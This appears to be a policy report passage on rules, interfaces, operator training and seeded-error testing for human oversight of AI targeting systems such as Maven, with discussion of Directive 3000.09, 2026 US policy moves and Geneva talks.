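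Civilians could help designers choose between such channels and avoid building one that people are too frightened to use. UNIDIR consulted experts and officials, and Klonowska interviewed military practitioners. Airwars collected accounts from families in Minab to document the strike and its victims. None of this work asked civilians how they would want to correct a targeting record, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence about indirect stakeholders. Researchers could ask people who have lived through air strikes whether they would give an army their coordinates, which warnings they would believe, and whom they would trust to pass on a correction.

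Casualty reports from the people affected come only after the harm, but they could still protect others if someone linked them to the data and software behind the strike. The opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Brian Hudson, 2026) proposes a way to force this link. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approval process, and the public would receive an explanation. Hudson compares this to software companies halting new releases after too many failures.

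The rule would be demanding in a large campaign. Hudson cites a figure of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, almost all supported by Maven. If one strike in 1,000 caused grave harm, the rule would apply 13 or 14 times, and commanders would argue each time about which missions were comparable. How often it applied would also depend on who decides whether the evidence is credible. In Somalia, American forces have confirmed only a small share of the civilian deaths that Airwars estimates, so a rule that relied on the military's own findings would rarely apply.

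## Rules and tests for interfaces and operator training

Hudson's stop rule would apply only after a strike had killed or injured civilians. Governments have rules that apply earlier, to the design of an interface and the training of its operators. These rules mostly describe a good interface or a well-trained operator in general terms, so an armed force can claim to comply without counting how many wrong outputs its operators catch.

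### Interface and training duties in Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets three requirements for the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It must be "readily understandable" to trained operators, for example by clearly showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

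The first requirement fits the 2003 shootdown of the American F/A-18 well, because a screen warning "will fire without approval" might have stopped the tactical director from readying the launchers. The requirements would have helped less with the Tornado, because the crew that fired did not know how loosely the aircraft matched a missile's profile. An interface can meet all three requirements without showing how old an image is or how reliable a label is. Another clause calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people could be engineers instead of operators.

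The military services must also certify that operators have had training in what the system can do and how to use it lawfully. They must review this training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits under realistic conditions. For many autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify before fielding that the interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate levels of human judgement. The directive gives no method or pass mark for this demonstration.

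The directive defines failure broadly enough to include human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", so a crew's misreading of a display can count as a failure of the weapon system. But it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It explicitly rejects reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing, and it does not specify a number for acceptable levels.

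The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The review also does not apply to operator-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Aegis and Patriot, whose crews were involved in the best-documented accidents, would seem to fit this exception when they defend against missiles, but they would still have to meet the interface, training and testing requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. The review may have had little effect in its early years. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through it.

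### The update ordered in 2026

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and last revised it in 2023 (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. No update appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

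The order worried some members of Congress. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. The military has a strong reason to want reliable weapons, since unreliable ones endanger the troops who use them, but that reason is weaker for errors that mainly endanger civilians.

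### Whether the rules reach decision-support software

The directive's interface requirements probably did not apply to the Maven display that staff used when planning the Minab strike, because the directive covers only weapon systems.

The directive requires rigorous testing of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that contains AI, so NOTUS describes too wide a gap when it reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific tests for it. That description is fair for a chatbot that summarises intelligence. The directive also sets out how officials can approve weapons that engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not require a human in the loop, although a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

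According to Just Security, it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that propose courses of action to a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that connects detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. This could bring target lists under the same interface and training requirements as missiles. But the Pentagon would have to decide where such a system ends. For example, it would have to decide whether to include databases, which few people would call weapons, although an outdated one contributed to the Minab strike.

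Other rules may narrow the gap. In the same memorandum, the White House ordered a policy on the use of AI in national security systems within 90 days. It also ordered standard testing methods and a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations, both within 120 days. These could cover decision-support software, but the memorandum calls for publishing the testing methods only "where appropriate".

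### International texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, includes a clause on training. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI or approve its use should be trained to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements that suit the context and to mitigate the risk of automation bias. The clause therefore covers a commander who approves a strike without touching the interface, and it is not restricted to weapons. However, the declaration is not legally binding.

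The Geneva expert group's draft also asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias, but not aversion to automation. A state could therefore follow it by teaching operators to be suspicious of every output, even if those operators then rejected correct warnings of incoming missiles.

Governments also disagree about the general standard that training and interfaces should meet. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several versions. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states told the Geneva group in September 2025 that they wanted "meaningful human control". Before testers could turn any of these phrases into a pass mark, they would have to decide what people should be able to notice and how quickly.

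At the Geneva talks in November 2026, states pledged further talks to develop new rules within two years, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement left open whether the rules would be binding. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". The Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) was more negative, describing the effort to establish rules as having run aground.

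### How to measure compliance

Testers could turn the American requirements into things they can count. The directive does not prescribe any of the measures in this table.

| Requirement | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| **Understandable interface** | Share of operators who correctly predict what the system will do next in each mode |
| **Feedback on status** | Time operators take to notice a change of mode or a lost data link |
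| **Clear procedures to deactivate** | Share of wrong engagements that operators stop in time |
| **Training in the system's limits** | Share of wrong outputs that operators catch, and share of right outputs that they reject |

For the last measure, testers have to know which outputs are wrong. They can deliberately mix known errors among correct outputs, which is called seeding. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to see whether screeners notice.

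To test a target-recommendation system, testers might prepare 900 correct recommendations and 100 wrong ones. Analysts would review them with the staffing, tools and deadlines of a real campaign, in shifts long enough to tire them. The wrong recommendations should contain different types of error. One might label a delivery truck as a rocket launcher, another might cite three reports that all repeat one source, and a third might rely on an old record of a building that is now a clinic. Analysts could catch the first by looking at the image but would need outside information to catch the last, so testers should report the results for each type. To measure omission errors, testers should also remove some correct alerts and see whether analysts find those threats by other means.

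The table shows why testers have to count both wrong approvals and needless rejections. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations rejected | Correct decisions | Errors among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyst who checks carefully** | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 935 of 1,000 | 2.3% |
| **Analyst who approves everything** | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 900 of 1,000 | 10% |
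| **Analyst who rejects 80% at random** | 80 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 260 of 1,000 | 10% |

A careful analyst makes only slightly more correct decisions than one who approves everything, and catches no more errors than one who rejects at random.

### The uncertainty in a score of 80 out of 100

If analysts catch 80 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate could easily be several points higher or lower. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

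*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share caught and *n* the number of seeded errors. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 100, this gives 80% ± 7.8 percentage points, or about 72% to 88%. An armed force that required a catch rate of at least 75% could not be confident that these analysts met it. By the same formula, they would have to catch 83 of the 100. Seeding 400 errors would halve the width of the interval, to about 76% to 84%.

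The formula treats every seeded error as independent, but some analysts are better than others, so results from the same analyst are correlated. If ten analysts each see ten of the errors and this correlation is 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, and the interval widens to about 69% to 91%. Testing a single analyst would avoid this problem, but the result would apply only to that person.

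Realistic error rates are harder to arrange. Analysts who find a mistake in every tenth recommendation will probably stay more alert than those who use a very reliable system. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, testers would need 100,000 recommendations to include 100 errors. At 20 seconds per recommendation, 20 analysts could review them all in about 28 hours each. At 30 minutes per recommendation, each analyst would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Testing with such rare errors is therefore practical only when analysts check each recommendation briefly. For longer checks, testers could seed a few errors a week into routine training and add up the results over a year.

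Seeding errors into live operations would be dangerous, because an analyst might approve a false target and the software might fail to remove it before a strike. Exercises are safer, and testers can tell analysts afterwards which recommendations were wrong, so the test can also train them. Armed forces could use the same test to find out whether courses like those at West Point improve people's judgement, or whether the changes made to Maven after Minab help its users catch old intelligence.

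### The state of operational testing

The Australian experiment with trainee officers came fairly close to this design, but it used short video clips, not a targeting system in service.

The directive requires realistic operational testing but does not require the Department of Defense to publish the results. Testers could therefore have run a seeded-error test without any figures becoming public. The directive also requires further testing when engineers change a system after its first operational tests, to check that the changes have not degraded "critical safety features". It does not specify whether these features include the operators' ability to catch errors. If they do not, a more persuasive model could pass the software tests even though it led operators to approve more wrong targets.

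The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for realistic testing and evaluates whether the weapons under the office's oversight meet them. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the office legally responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected against enemies who adapt.

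The committee's draft would also make errors easier to study. Systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown depended on such records. The Pentagon would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the near misses would add cases that accident investigations leave out. The draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

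### Strict requirements and the cost of delay

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a strict legal requirement that AI systems be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to document the training data, the known ways the system fails and the uses it suits. Machine-learning systems can fail without warning when conditions differ from their training data, and the group expects operators under time pressure to approve their outputs automatically. It argues that certification has to happen early because the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, when units depend on it and the programme has supporters who will resist changes.

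The argument about timing is convincing, because adding the age of an image to a display would be much cheaper before thousands of people had learned to use it. The group's prediction about operators is less certain, because soldiers in several experiments were reluctant to follow AI advice.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds would prevent the most extreme haste, but it is too short for most of the checks that could reveal an error. The Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target still checked only whether the target was a man. It would be better to require that people catch a minimum share of the errors deliberately placed in a test, because this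 measures whether they use the time they have.

Opponents of strict rules can reply that delay also leads to deaths. The White House complains in its memorandum that "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI that could protect American troops and reduce harm to civilians. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months, and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that autonomy can keep soldiers out of danger and let a weapon continue its mission when an enemy jams its communications.

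This disagreement depends on whether a test would save more lives than the delay would lose. If a system would save *b* lives a month and a test delays it by *t* months, the delay loses *bt* lives. If the test has a probability *q* of revealing a flaw that would otherwise kill *H* people, it saves *qH* lives on average, so it is worth the delay when *qH* is greater than *bt*. For example, again with invented numbers, if the system would save five lives a month, the test takes four months and the flaw would kill 100 people, the test needs more than a 20% chance of finding the flaw to be worthwhile. But nobody knows *b* before testing either, so the claim that a system will save lives also needs evidence. The answer also depends on whether *H* includes civilians on the other side.

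Extra work for operators is most dangerous in missile defence. If a crew has ten seconds to fire an interceptor, a mandatory five-second pause uses half of them. Both the directive and Americans for Responsible Innovation make exceptions for such cases. The case for strict requirements is stronger for target lists that staff prepare hours or days before a strike. If each of the 1,000 test recommendations took ten minutes to review, twenty analysts could finish in a little over eight hours. The test would therefore delay the software by about one working day, plus the time to prepare the recommendations.
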